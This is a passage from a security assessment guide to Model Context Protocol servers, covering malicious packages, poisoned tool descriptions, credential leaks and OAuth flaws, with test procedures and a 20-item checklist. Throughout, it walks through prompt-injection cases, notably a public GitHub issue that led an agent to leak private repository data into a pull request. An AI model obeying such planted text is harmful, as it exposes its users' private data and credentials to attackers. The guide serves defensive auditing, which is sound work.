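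Somebody therefore has to update the lock file. Lagermann recommends following the maintainers' advice on timing. The servers he maintains get a vulnerability review every night and, if necessary, an update the next morning with a list of changes. A company without that capacity could check its lock files against a vulnerability database each day and install security fixes promptly. It could wait a week before installing other releases, which would avoid most of those that attackers hijack for a few hours.

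An assessor can test a pin by clearing the launcher's cache on an isolated machine, starting the server again and comparing the installed packages with the approved list. A real update could take days to arrive, so it's quicker to point the launcher at a private registry that holds a newer, harmless version of one dependency. The check passes if the server still loads the old version.

A package list records names and versions, so it would miss a file that somebody edited after installation. Help Net Security's *Open-source MCP server monitoring for Python apps* (2026) describes a BlueRock sensor that records the SHA-256 hash of each module file a Python server loads, including files from indirect dependencies. The free version doesn't block anything and only writes these records to a folder in the user's home directory. A company using it should forward them to another machine before hostile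 code can alter them.

The program that installs the code must also check that it received the pinned version. In May 2026, the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check this for plugins, which are add-ons that can include MCP servers. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how an attacker could silently replace a trusted plugin.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the vulnerability arose because the agents requested the pinned commit from git but did not check which commit they received. An attacker could exploit three of the four by creating a branch whose name looked like the commit's hash. GitHub forbids such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow them. Claude Code and Codex fetch the commit again during automatic updates, so the attacker's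 commit could reach an installed plugin without any action by the user.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 18 September 2026, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had chosen to retire Gemini CLI instead of patching it.

Some plugins are not pinned to a version. Red Hat Developer (2026) warns that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is on the default branch at that moment. A plugin's command may call a script that reaches an MCP server, but the user approves only the original installation.

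### Postmark-mcp: new behaviour under the same description

In September 2025, an attacker changed what an email tool did without changing how it appeared to the model. The tool, an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, imitated the email service Postmark. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

The first 15 or so versions of the postmark-mcp package worked as promised. According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, the only change in version 1.0.16 was to blind-copy (BCC) an address the attacker controlled on every email the agent sent. This implies that the tool's description stayed the same. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives the release date as 17 September 2025 and lists password reset links and invoices among the kinds of email exposed.

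ThaiCERT also reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm. That figure probably includes the harmless versions, so it doesn't establish how many organisations lost email.

Neither a definition digest nor a digest of a launch entry that always fetched the newest version would have detected the harmful line. Pinning the package to 1.0.15 would have kept the line out, at least until somebody updated the package without reading the code. The origin check would have caught the problem earlier, because anyone who looked for the package in Postmark's documentation would have learned that it was not Postmark's.

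A network filter might not have helped either. A mail service delivers blind copies itself, so a server that sends its email through Postmark would contact only Postmark, which any sensible filter would allow. An assessor can find the extra recipient by sending an email to a test address and reading the full recipient list in the mail service's log. The assessor needs to repeat this test after each update.

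A server's behavior could also change some time after an update. PolicyLayer, a vendor, describes servers whose code behaves harmlessly until a certain date, a certain number of calls or an outside signal. A single clean test of a new version would not rule this out.

### The change tests

The assessor can use one of the practice servers from the approval checks, with its `read_note` and `send_note` tools. For each row below, the assessor restores the original server, approves it with always-allow and makes one change. The assessor then calls the tool in the open session, forces the client to fetch the tool list again and repeats the call. After restarting the host, the assessor calls the tool a third time.

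| Change | Expected in the open session | Expected after a restart | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word in a description | The host withholds the new text and asks, showing both versions | The same | No new prompt in the study that Waxell cites, which was not broken down by session |
| A new text parameter in `read_note` | The host withholds the tool and asks | The same | Not established |
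| `readOnlyHint` changed from false to true | The host asks, and does not relax its prompts meanwhile | The same | Not established |
| A new tool, `delete_note` | The new tool is unavailable until approval; the others work | The same | Typical hosts accept every tool, now and later, according to Metere |
| Launch command or server address | The host asks before it uses the new entry | The same | Cursor before 1.3 ran a new command silently at sync and on reopening; since 1.3 it asks |
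| Package version | The running process keeps the approved code | Only the approved version starts | An entry with no fixed version can fetch new code at the next session |
| Dependency version | The running process keeps the approved code | Only the approved set loads | Help Net Security: one release ran with 15 sets, across restarts |
| Behaviour alone: `send_note` copies each note to a second test address | No prompt; a limit outside the server stops the copy, or a log reveals it | The same | `postmark-mcp` sent the copies |

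For the first four rows, an approval prompt shown when the agent calls the tool comes too late, because a poisoned description can affect the model as soon as the model receives it. The assessor therefore needs the tool list that the host sent to the model, and the check passes only if the new text did not appear in that list until somebody approved the change. If the user refuses, the host should remove the tool, because keeping the old description would leave the model calling a server that may no longer match it.

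A host that caches the tool list can appear to pass only because it has not yet received the new description. The server's log shows when the client last fetched the list.

Two extra trials measure false alarms. In one, the assessor changes nothing and restarts the host. In the other, the server returns the same definition with its keys in a different order. Neither should produce a prompt.

The last column is weak evidence about the hosts a company uses today. The Cursor result comes from the researchers who found the flaw, and they tested the repaired version in 2025. Metere's statement is about hosts in general and isn't based on testing each product. In Claude Code, a saved rule for all of a server's tools would presumably cover a tool that the operator adds later. The cells marked "not established" matter because the addition tool in Invariant Labs' first demonstration used an extra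 parameter to steal a private key. The assessor should replace the column with results from the company's own hosts and record each host's version.

### Where consent works and where it doesn't

Asking for approval again makes sense when the host can detect the change and a person can judge it. Changes to descriptions, parameters, annotations, launch commands and server addresses meet both conditions, as do new tools. For example, a reviewer can read a new sentence in a description and ask why it mentions WhatsApp.

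Nobody can sensibly judge 23 package updates from a prompt. The company needs to pin package versions and dependencies, check automatically that the installed files match, and make someone responsible for updates. Public catalogues can do some of this. Docker now ties each local server in its MCP registry to a specific Git commit, so a change to the developer's main branch doesn't automatically enter the next build. Pinning the commit alone doesn't pin the dependencies, though, as Corelight's entries showed.

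A server's behaviour can change even when its description does not, and the company has no code to pin when the server is remote. It can only limit what the server receives and what its credentials permit, and check the connected services' logs for unexpected results.

Local servers allow tighter limits. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) describes an open-source platform that runs each server in its own container, with a short list of permissions and none of the machine's credentials by default. The platform can also filter network traffic, which could stop a hijacked dependency from sending a stolen key to an unknown address, even if the user had approved the server and its description had never changed. Enforcing access rules for each user and keeping an audit log take more work, because the company has to connect ToolHive to its own login and monitoring systems.

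## Keeping credentials apart: the GitHub server and the Python SDK flaw

Even a server that runs in its own container needs at least one secret, such as the token for the ticket system. Credential isolation means that no other server can read that secret or use the access it gives. Isolation fails if a program on the same laptop reads the secret from disk, a client sends it to the wrong address, or a second service accepts a token meant for the first. A single credential can also grant such broad access that one server exposes data the company wanted to keep separate, as GitHub's server did in a 2025 demonstration.

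### How secrets reach a server

The simplest method is to write the secret into the host's configuration file. Here is an invented example with two local servers:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "customers": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["/opt/customers/server.js"],
      "env": { "CUSTOMERS_API_KEY": "marker-customers-7f3a" }
    },
    "image-tool": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["/opt/image-tool/server.js"]
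    }
  }
}
```

The host gives the key only to the customer server. But the image tool runs under the same user account, so it can read the key from this file. Letting only the owner read the file would block a colleague's account but not the image tool, because operating systems normally apply file permissions to users, not to individual programs.

Other storage methods close some of these gaps:

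| Where the secret is | Who else can read it on an ordinary laptop | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text in a configuration file | Any unconfined program the user runs, and anyone with a copy of the file | Backups and repositories |
| Environment variable | On Linux, usually any unconfined program the same user runs, through the `/proc` folder | Whether the host passes its whole environment to every server |
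| OAuth token stored by the host | Depends on the host: a plain file is as exposed as the configuration file | Where the host keeps the token, and when it expires |
| Gateway or vault | No local program, if the gateway adds the secret to the outgoing request itself | The laptop's own login to the gateway |

A vault no longer protects a secret once a local server receives it at startup. Even if the secret never leaves the gateway, another program on the laptop might steal the laptop's gateway login and use it to make calls.

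The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox with few privileges, and that they warn users that these servers otherwise have the same privileges as the client. A host can omit both measures and still conform.

A remote server can't normally read the laptop's files, but a flaw in the client can give it access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes such a flaw in OpenCode, a coding agent. On Windows, a malicious remote server could put a command inside the web address that OpenCode opened for an OAuth sign-in, and the command would run on the developer's machine. The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. OpenCode's developer fixed it in 1.18.33 without a CVE number or an advisory, and said malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. An assessor should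 not assume a remote server is harmless to local secrets.

The same article reports a breach of OpenCode's Console, which teams use to share centrally managed keys for AI models. The attackers reached a legacy system behind a hosted key proxy and exposed keys that users had stored there. Storing keys centrally leaves fewer copies to protect, but one break-in can expose many customers' keys, so a company should assess its gateway at least as carefully as a server.

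Astrix Security surveyed about 5,200 open-source servers in 2025 and found that 53% relied on long-lived API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* also raises concerns about the static keys and service account passwords that developers create for agents. Both companies sell products for managing credentials, and the Astrix figures are now old.

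In a newer measurement, Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers required no authentication. The match with Astrix's 53% is a coincidence, because Astrix measured how servers use secrets. Aleinikov's figure comes from a personal blog, and some of these servers may offer only public information. An open server is dangerous if it holds its operator's key to a private service, because anyone who finds the server's address can use the key's access to that service.

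### The GitHub server: one grant for public and private data

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker can get private data without stealing a credential. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official server, using an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pacman game. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue, a thread for reporting bugs, in a public repository.

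The researchers posted an issue complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition. In it, they asked the reader to read the readme files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author. The account's owner then asked the agent, which ran Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

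heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server works on the user's account. Every call used a valid credential at the service that had issued it, so storing the token in a vault would not have prevented the access.

GitHub lets users restrict a token to chosen repositories. A token that covered only the Pacman game would have stopped this leak, because GitHub would have refused the requests for private files whatever the agent decided. Invariant Labs objects that token permissions are often too rigid for agents. A developer who works on ten repositories would have to keep switching tokens, and might well go back to a broad one.

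The company proposes a rule, enforced by its own product, limiting the agent to one repository per session. The developer could keep a broad token, and the rule would have blocked the attack when the agent moved from the public repository to a private one. It would also block legitimate work across two repositories. The published example compares the `repo` and `owner` arguments of successive calls, so a search tool that returns text from many repositories in one call would need a separate rule.

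Invariant Labs also claims that the problem affects any agent using the server, regardless of the model. The demonstration doesn't establish this, since it used one model on demo repositories and Invariant Labs reports no success rate. A newer model might refuse, but the token would still give access to the private repositories.

### The Python SDK flaw: secrets sent to a hostile server

In the GitHub case the credential did not leak, but a flaw in MCP's official Python SDK could make a client send its credentials to an attacker. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) summarises the maintainers' advisory and the work of Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw.

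The client secret is a long-lived password that identifies the application to an authorization server. After the user signs in, the client receives a short-lived authorization code, which it exchanges for an access token. The PKCE proof key is a one-time value that the client reveals only during this exchange, so a thief who has only the code can't redeem it.

The attack works as follows:

1. The application connects to a hostile MCP server and asks which authorization server to use.
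2. The hostile server either names an authorization server that the attacker runs, or returns login details that name the user's real service but give the attacker's address as the token endpoint, where clients exchange codes for tokens.
3. The SDK doesn't always check this answer. It sends the client secret, the authorization code and the proof key to the attacker's address.
4. The attacker presents them to the real service and receives an access token with all the permissions the application has.

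Cycode demonstrated the full exchange in a test. PKCE gives no protection because the client sends the proof key along with the code. A person signing in approves the genuine page, so they see nothing suspicious. Applications that sign in on their own behalf don't need a person to approve anything, so the advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for them and 6.5 for interactive sign-ins.

| SDK line | Affected versions | Fixed in |
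|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The flaw affects HTTP client applications that use the SDK's OAuth providers (the classes that handle sign-in). Servers built with the SDK, stdio clients, and clients that attach their own tokens are not affected. In the fixed versions, the client determines the expected authorization server before fetching any login details, and rejects details that name a different server.

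The advisory warns that for two of the providers, `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, the SDK's reference page, explains that this parameter names the authorization server the credentials belong to. The SDK can't safely determine which server that is, because a developer supplies the credentials in advance and the only other information about where to send them comes from the MCP server. An older provider, `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, has no such parameter, so developers have to replace it.

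Version 1.30.0 warns about a missing `issuer`, but Python hides this kind of warning by default. An assessor can find the relevant code with one command:

```sh
grep -rnE -A10 "(ClientCredentials|PrivateKeyJWT|RFC7523)OAuth(Client)?Provider" src/
```

This prints each use of the three classes and the ten lines after it, where the parameter should appear. The assessor should also check the installed version directly, because a scanner that relies on advisory lists could miss the flaw. It had no CVE number on 29 September 2026, and in November it was still missing from GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*.

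After the upgrade, developers should clear stored client registrations once, because old ones aren't tied to an authorization server. If the application may have connected to an untrusted server, they should also change the client secret and revoke its tokens.

To test the repair, the assessor gives the application a fake client secret, records a test login service as the secret's owner, and connects the application to a practice server. In the first run, the practice server directs the application to a second authorization server at an address the assessor controls. In the second run, it lists the correct login service but gives the assessor's address as the token endpoint. The repair passes if the application doesn't send the secret, an authorization code or a proof key to that address in either run.

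The weakness was known well before September. In early 2026 the security researcher Billieres reported it to Anthropic, which confirmed that the attack was viable and closed the report as a duplicate. A public proposal to make issuer checks mandatory already existed. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains that the problem is more serious for MCP than for most uses of OAuth because OAuth developed with many applications using one authorization server, whereas one MCP host may use many authorization servers, any of which could belong to an attacker.

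The July 2026 revision partly addresses this with a rule that clients check who sent an authorization response. According to Model Context Protocol, this check protects a client only if the honest authorization server includes its identity in the response. An application that signs in without a person receives no such response, so its credentials must be tied to their issuer in advance.

Clients can also leak static keys. GitLab lists another flaw in the Python SDK, which followed redirects to other sites and forwarded custom headers that might contain an API key. A malicious operator would already have the key for its own server, so this matters mostly when an honest server's address redirects somewhere unexpected. The assessor can add a third run in which the practice server redirects the client to another test address, and check that no key arrives there.

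### Token audience and token passthrough

An access token often contains readable fields that limit its use. This one belongs to the invented ticket server:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example/mcp",
  "scope": "tickets.read tickets.write",
  "exp": 1791331200
}
```

The `iss` field names the authorization server that issued the token, `aud` the service the token is meant for, and `exp` the time it expires. Suppose the calendar server uses the same authorization server as the ticket server but checks only a token's signature and expiry time. The ticket server's operator could then take the token that an employee's client sends and use it to read that employee's calendar. The Model Context Protocol's ban on accepting tokens issued for other services is meant to prevent this.

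Gupta's *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that audience-bound tokens have been mandatory since mid-2025, but official software still failed to enforce this in 2026. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports five advisories for the official TypeScript SDK, published on 20 October. One, the medium-rated CVE-2026-111771, concerns servers that accepted tokens issued for other services. It affects the `sdk` package from 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 and the `server` package from 2.0.0 to 2.2.0. Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 contain the fix, but the developer also has to change a setting, so, as with the Python SDK, a version number alone is not enough evidence for a pass.

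A token can also have an audience that is too broad. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers in Python, ignored the server name the client requested and issued tokens for the base address of its sign-in service. GCVE's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026) describes the result as token reuse across MCP servers. A server that checked the audience correctly would still have accepted a token requested for another server, because both expected the same audience.

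Token passthrough means forwarding a client's token unchanged to another service. If the ticket server passes the employee's token to the ticket database, the database can't distinguish requests sent through the server from those sent directly by the token's holder. Its logs may attribute a request to the wrong program, and anyone who steals the token may be able to bypass the server's request limits. The server should instead obtain a second token, issued for the database, and keep it away from the client.

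A server needs to check whose token it receives, as well as whether the token is valid. Another advisory in GitLab's list covers older Python SDK servers that matched requests to sessions by the session identifier alone. Anyone who learned the identifier could send requests in that session, even with a token issued to a different user. The new protocol version has no sessions, but a server can still issue its own identifiers, such as one for a shopping cart. Under the official guidance, servers must not treat possession of such an identifier as proof of identity. An assessor can test this by having one test user present another's identifier and checking that the server refuses the request.

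### The confused deputy and the consent screen

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. In MCP, the program at risk is usually a proxy server, which connects many clients to an outside service such as GitHub and signs in there under one fixed client ID. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* finds that most MCP servers are proxies of this kind, because their developers have to fit them into existing OAuth systems.

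Model Context Protocol describes the attack:

1. A user signs in through the proxy, and the outside service stores a cookie in the browser recording that the user approved the proxy's client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own address as the place to send authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a sign-in for this new client.
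4. The outside service recognises the cookie and skips its consent screen, since it sees only the proxy's familiar ID.
5. The proxy sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and acts as the user.

The proxy must therefore show a consent screen of its own before it forwards anyone to the outside service, and must remember approvals for each client separately. The official guidance requires this screen to:

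- name the client that is asking for access;
- list the permissions requested at the outside service;
- show the address that will receive the tokens;
- protect against forged requests;
- prevent other websites from embedding it in a frame, where a disguised button could trick the user into clicking "Allow".

The proxy must also compare the receiving address with the registered one character for character.

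A consent screen can meet the display requirements and still fail to protect the user. Mondoo's *GHSA-rww4-4w9c-7733* describes a FastMCP flaw in which the attacker gave consent in their own browser, copied the GitHub link that came next, and sent it to the victim. GitHub skipped its consent page because the victim had approved the same proxy before, and FastMCP's proxy didn't check that the victim's browser was the one that had consented. The attacker's client then received access to the victim's account. To prevent this, the proxy has to set a short-lived cookie after consent and require it when the browser returns from GitHub.

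An earlier FastMCP advisory of the same type, GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025), concerns account takeover when developers used FastMCP with Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Entra ID doesn't let new clients register themselves, so the FastMCP server has to act as the authorization provider for all of them.

Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* shows how a developer can build a suitable page. Its example displays the receiving hostname in bold, lets the user untick individual permissions, and warns the user when access will go to an app on their own computer. That warning is useful because a hostile local program can show the user a well-known client's name and then collect the authorization code on the user's machine.

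An assessor needs the proxy owner's permission and two test users to check a consent screen. The first user approves one client. The assessor then registers a second client with a different receiving address and opens its sign-in link in the same browser. The proxy passes this first part of the test if it shows a new consent screen with the correct name, permissions and receiving address, and sends no code if the user refuses.

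For the second part, the assessor approves the client in one browser, stops at the link to the outside service, and opens that link in the other user's browser. The proxy passes if it rejects the second browser when it returns from the service. The assessor keeps the screenshots and the proxy's log.

### Testing the separation

**Reading another server's secret.** The assessor gives each server on an isolated machine a different fake secret, such as `marker-customers-7f3a` and `marker-tickets-c921`. Then a practice server, which the host starts in the usual way, searches for them. On Linux, its search could begin like this:

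```sh
grep -rhoE "marker-[a-z]+-[0-9a-f]+" ~/.cursor ~/.claude.json 2>/dev/null
for p in /proc/[0-9]*; do
  cat "$p/environ" 2>/dev/null | tr '\0' '\n' | grep "marker-"
done
```

The first line searches two configuration locations, and the loop searches the environments of running programs. The assessor adds any other places where the company's hosts store tokens. The check passes if the practice server finds only its own marker. An unconfined server will probably fail, and the assessor can then repeat the search with each server in a container or under its own user account. Either should restrict what the practice server can read.

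To test whether one server accepts another's token, the assessor signs in to the first server with a test account, confirms that the resulting token works there, and then sends it to the second server with a request to list its tools. The second server passes if it rejects the token with status 401, the HTTP code for missing or invalid authentication.

The invented company has six remote servers, which makes 30 ordered pairs to test. Servers that trust different authorization servers will normally reject each other's tokens even if they never check the audience, so a rejection in those tests is little evidence that a server checks it. If four of the six share the company's own authorization server, the assessor should test the 12 pairs among them first. Each test gives the second server's operator a live token, so the assessor should use an account without real data and revoke the token afterwards.

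**Comparing permissions with needs.** For each server, the assessor lists the permissions granted, the tools that use them and the employees' tasks that use those tools. A server passes if every permission has a current use. Many will fail at first, because a client requests every permission a server advertises unless the server specifies which ones it needs.

The list should cover data as well as actions. A GitHub token with only "read" permission may still be able to read every private repository. To test this, the assessor can openly ask the agent for a harmless file in a repository that no task needs, and check the server's log to confirm that the agent made the call. GitHub should refuse the call. If the agent declines to try, the assessor sends the request directly with the same token.

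**Revoking one credential.** The assessor revokes the ticket server's token, then tries every server again immediately and at intervals. Only the ticket server should stop working, and it should stop within the time the company's policy allows. If the calendar server stops too, the two share a credential. If the ticket server keeps working, it may have a second credential, or it may accept the revoked token until that token expires. If tokens last an hour, a thief could keep using a stolen one for almost an hour after the company revoked it.

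**Searching logs and the model's context.** After a normal day's tasks on the test machine, the assessor searches for the markers in the host's logs, saved conversations, gateway logs and the recorded input to the model. The search should also cover common encodings such as Base64, since a plain text search would miss an encoded marker. Some tasks should use an expired or invalid secret, because programs sometimes print a rejected key in an error message, which an MCP server may return to the model. The check passes if no marker appears. A secret in the model's context is particularly dangerous because the model can copy it into the arguments of any later call.

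### What separate credentials cannot prevent

Suppose the support assistant has a ticket server, a customer database server and an email server. Each runs in its own container with its own narrow token, and all five tests pass. A stranger then submits a ticket telling the assistant to look up another customer's address and email it to the sender. If the model complies, it reads the address with the database token and sends it with the email token. Both services are correct to accept their tokens, and no server has access to another's token. The address passes through the model's context, which contains the results from all three servers.

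*GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison's note on the 2025 case, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. GitHub's server supplied all three by itself, whereas in the support assistant each comes from a different server.

To test for this, the assessor puts a marker in a practice customer record and adds a practice ticket with an instruction to email the marker to an outside test address. The assessor then asks the assistant to summarise the day's tickets. The marker should not reach the test address. If the model ignores the instruction, the assessor directly makes the database and email calls needed to carry it out, using the assistant's gateway and tokens.

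Limiting the email tool to addresses already attached to the ticket wouldn't help here, because the attacker wrote the ticket. Limiting it to colleagues would block this route, but the assistant could no longer reply to customers automatically. The company could also split the work between two assistants, one that reads tickets and sends replies but can't reach the database, and another that looks up customers but receives no ticket text and can't send anything. A support worker would then have to pass the needed details from one to the other for every ticket that involves account data.

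## A complete checklist and the published guides behind it

The tests from the documented cases fit into one checklist of 20 checks. Several organisations have published guides to the same risks, and comparing the checklist with them shows which checks have wider support and which rest mainly on the cases. The main guides, in order of date, are:

- OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), from 4 November 2025, is a cheat sheet for organisations that connect servers run by others. Its topics include tool poisoning, client sandboxing, server discovery and human oversight.
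- The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is a white paper for security staff and developers who build or connect servers. The coalition (CoSAI) is an industry project, and the paper's editors work at NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google. CoSAI's governing board approved the text on 8 January, but it still has the heading "Status: Draft".
- OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026), from 16 February, is for software architects, platform engineers and development teams.
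- CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026), from 20 April, applies the CIS Controls, a general list of security measures, to MCP. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) wrote it with two security companies, Astrix Security and Cequence Security, for enterprises that already use the Controls.
- NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) is version 1.0 of an information sheet that the US National Security Agency released in May. It makes nine recommendations for organisations that use MCP in production or where the stakes are high. The agency wrote it mainly for national security and defence systems but allows anyone to share it.
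- OWASP's *MCP Top 10* lists ten risks for developers and security staff. In November 2026 OWASP's road map still placed the list in its beta phase, with a final release to follow.

All five dated guides came out before the protocol revision of 28 July 2026, so an assessor can't rely on them for cached tool lists or for parameters that the client copies into readable headers.

Agreement between the guides is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four guides that recommend the same measure may be drawing on the same few demonstrations. The NSA, for example, cites CoSAI's work and takes its GitHub and WhatsApp examples from Invariant Labs.

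### Gaps and disagreements

The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change. None of its nine recommendations is to test for this by changing a server and checking whether the host prompts the user for approval again. The closest is to scan the network regularly and report what has changed since the previous scan. That report can reveal a new server or one that has moved to another port, but it may miss a new sentence in a tool description.

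CIS comes closer to closing this gap. Its *Securing the Integration Protocol*, a summary of the companion guide, requires capability baselines (stored records of what each server offers), drift detection, and denial of new capabilities by default. Denial by default would block a new tool, but it might not block a new sentence in an old tool's description, depending on how a company defines a capability. Drift detection might only send an alert, and the model would then receive the new text before anyone reviewed it. The checklist therefore requires the host or gateway to withhold changed text until someone approves it.

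CoSAI recommends regular re-certification of approved servers but gives no interval. A server's operator could change a description the day after a review.

A Top 10 lists risks, so an assessor has to turn each entry into a test. LatticeFlow AI's version of the OWASP list, *OWASP / MCP Top 10*, adds three controls for each risk, but its evaluation section contains only the note "No evaluation mapping defined yet". The sixth risk is called "Intent Flow Subversion" in LatticeFlow AI's version and "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads" in OWASP's. An assessment report that cites the Top 10 should give the date of the copy it used.

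At least one entry, OWASP's *Lack of Audit and Telemetry* (2025), includes tests. It lists eight signs of inadequate logging and recommends trying to tamper with the logs. Its reference list contains only the placeholder "abc", which shows how unfinished the project is.

The guides appear to disagree about local servers. The NSA advises organisations that process private data to "always prefer a local instance" to reduce the risk of leaks. CoSAI considers a server on the same machine as the client appropriate for development and personal use, but warns that it may not be isolated enough for sensitive data in production. The two may mean different things by "local". The NSA also mentions enrolling servers in a registry for internal use, which suggests a server run by the organisation, not necessarily one on each employee's laptop. A sandboxed server on a company machine would satisfy both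 guides.

CoSAI suggests two ways to keep people in control of risky calls. A company can lock the host's settings so that ordinary users can't switch off the confirmation prompt, or the server can ask the user for confirmation. Confirmation by the server helps only if the server's operator is honest. Locking the prompt preserves the user's chance to refuse but adds to approval fatigue, which CoSAI lists as a threat. The checklist tests what the prompt shows and then what happens when a user accepts every prompt.

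The checklist deliberately omits two recommendations. CoSAI says organisations must run servers and clients in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, and the NSA recommends signing sensitive messages. These measures make tampering harder, but they don't stop a dishonest developer, and a company can seldom impose either on an outside vendor.

### The checklist

The method column is only a reminder of each procedure. In the last column, codes such as MCP09 refer to entries in OWASP's Top 10, and "problem only" means that the guide describes the danger without recommending the measure.

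| Check | Method | Pass condition | Evidence to keep | Guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Server list | Collect from all six sources; plant three test servers | The list includes all three | Dated exports, number of machines covered | NSA, CoSAI; OWASP MCP09 |
| 2. Approval on record | Compare the list with the approvals | Every active server has an owner and a dated approval | Approval records | CIS, CoSAI |
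| 3. Origin | Look up each package, repository or domain | The approved operator still runs it, and somebody maintains it | Dated lookups | NSA, CIS, CoSAI |
| 4. Definitions | Read every field, including text the host sends to the model | A named reviewer can explain each instruction | Saved tool lists, notes, digests | CIS; OWASP MCP03 |
| 5. Planted marker | Run ordinary tasks with a fake secret within reach | The secret goes nowhere | Call and network logs | No such test in NSA or CoSAI |
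| 6. Prompt content | Request a call with long arguments, then refuse | The prompt shows everything; no call follows | Screenshots, server log | CoSAI |
| 7. Saved approvals | Choose always-allow, then vary file, tool, server and time | The approval stays within company policy | Settings files, screenshots | No such test in NSA or CoSAI |
| 8. Starting a local server | Add an entry whose command creates a marker file | Nothing runs until an authorised person approves the full command | Marker file search, screenshots | CoSAI, for unsigned code only |
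| 9. Approving everything | Accept every prompt while the agent tries to send out a fake password | A control outside the model stops it | Log of the control that acted | NSA, CoSAI |
| 10. Changed definition | Change a word, a parameter, an annotation and the set of tools | The model gets no new text before approval | Tool lists before and after | CIS; NSA, problem only |
| 11. Changed launch entry | Change the command or address under the same name | The host asks before it uses the entry | Both entries, screenshots | CoSAI, problem only |
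| 12. Frozen code | Offer a newer dependency from a test registry | The approved version still loads | Package lists with hashes | CoSAI; OWASP MCP04 |
| 13. Secrets kept apart | Give each server a fake secret; search from a practice server | It finds only its own | Search output | NSA, CoSAI |
| 14. Token audience | Send one server's token to another | Status 401 | Request and response, without the token | CIS |
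| 15. Sign-in secrets | Let a practice server name a false login address | No secret, code or proof key arrives there | Log of the false address | No such test in NSA or CoSAI |
| 16. Permissions | Compare each permission with current tasks; try a file no task needs | Every permission has a use; the service refuses the file | Permission list, refusal | NSA, CoSAI, CIS; OWASP MCP02 |
| 17. Revocation | Revoke one server's token | Only that server stops, within the set time | Timed results | NSA, problem only |
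| 18. Combined access | Plant an instruction in outside text and a marker in private data | The marker does not leave, even by direct calls | Logs of all the servers involved | NSA, in part |
| 19. Complete call log | Make a known set of calls | Every call is in the central log | Both lists | NSA, CoSAI, OWASP |
| 20. Protected, usable log | Tamper with a practice copy; reconstruct a planted incident | An alert follows; the reconstruction is correct | Alert, written reconstruction | OWASP, CoSAI |

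A company that runs its own proxy server should add the consent-screen test. Each check's result is pass, fail, not run or not applicable, and the last two need a reason.

### Checking the logs

Logs should let an investigator work out, weeks after an incident, what an agent did and why. The NSA asks for a record of every tool call, with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. CoSAI adds the prompt that led to the call. OWASP lists the time, agent, session, tool, parameters, response summary and, if applicable, user. The July 2026 revision removed the protocol's session identifier, so the host or gateway has to create its own identifier for each task.

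LatticeFlow AI adds a control under which agents log a hash of the tool definition with each call. That would miss Invariant Labs' email attack, where the agent called an honest email tool and the hostile text was in the description of an addition tool. A digest of the whole tool list that the model received would cover both. An entry for the support worker's assistant could look like this:

```json
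{
  "time": "2026-11-02T10:14:07Z",
  "user": "support-07",
  "agent": "desktop-assistant",
  "task": "t-5518",
  "server": "https://tickets.example/mcp",
  "tool": "update_ticket",
  "tool_list_digest": "list-digest-0412",
  "arguments": {
    "ticket": 4417,
    "comment": "[masked, 212 characters]"
  },
  "approval": "user accepted prompt",
  "result_digest": "result-digest-8830"
}
```

The digests are shortened labels here.

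The guides differ on how much of a tool call's arguments to log. CIS recommends logging identifiers and leaving out sensitive content, whereas the NSA wants the exact parameters. In Invariant Labs' first demonstration, the agent sent the stolen key off the machine in an argument. A log of identifiers would show only that the agent had added two numbers, while a log of exact parameters would reveal the theft but also contain another copy of the key.

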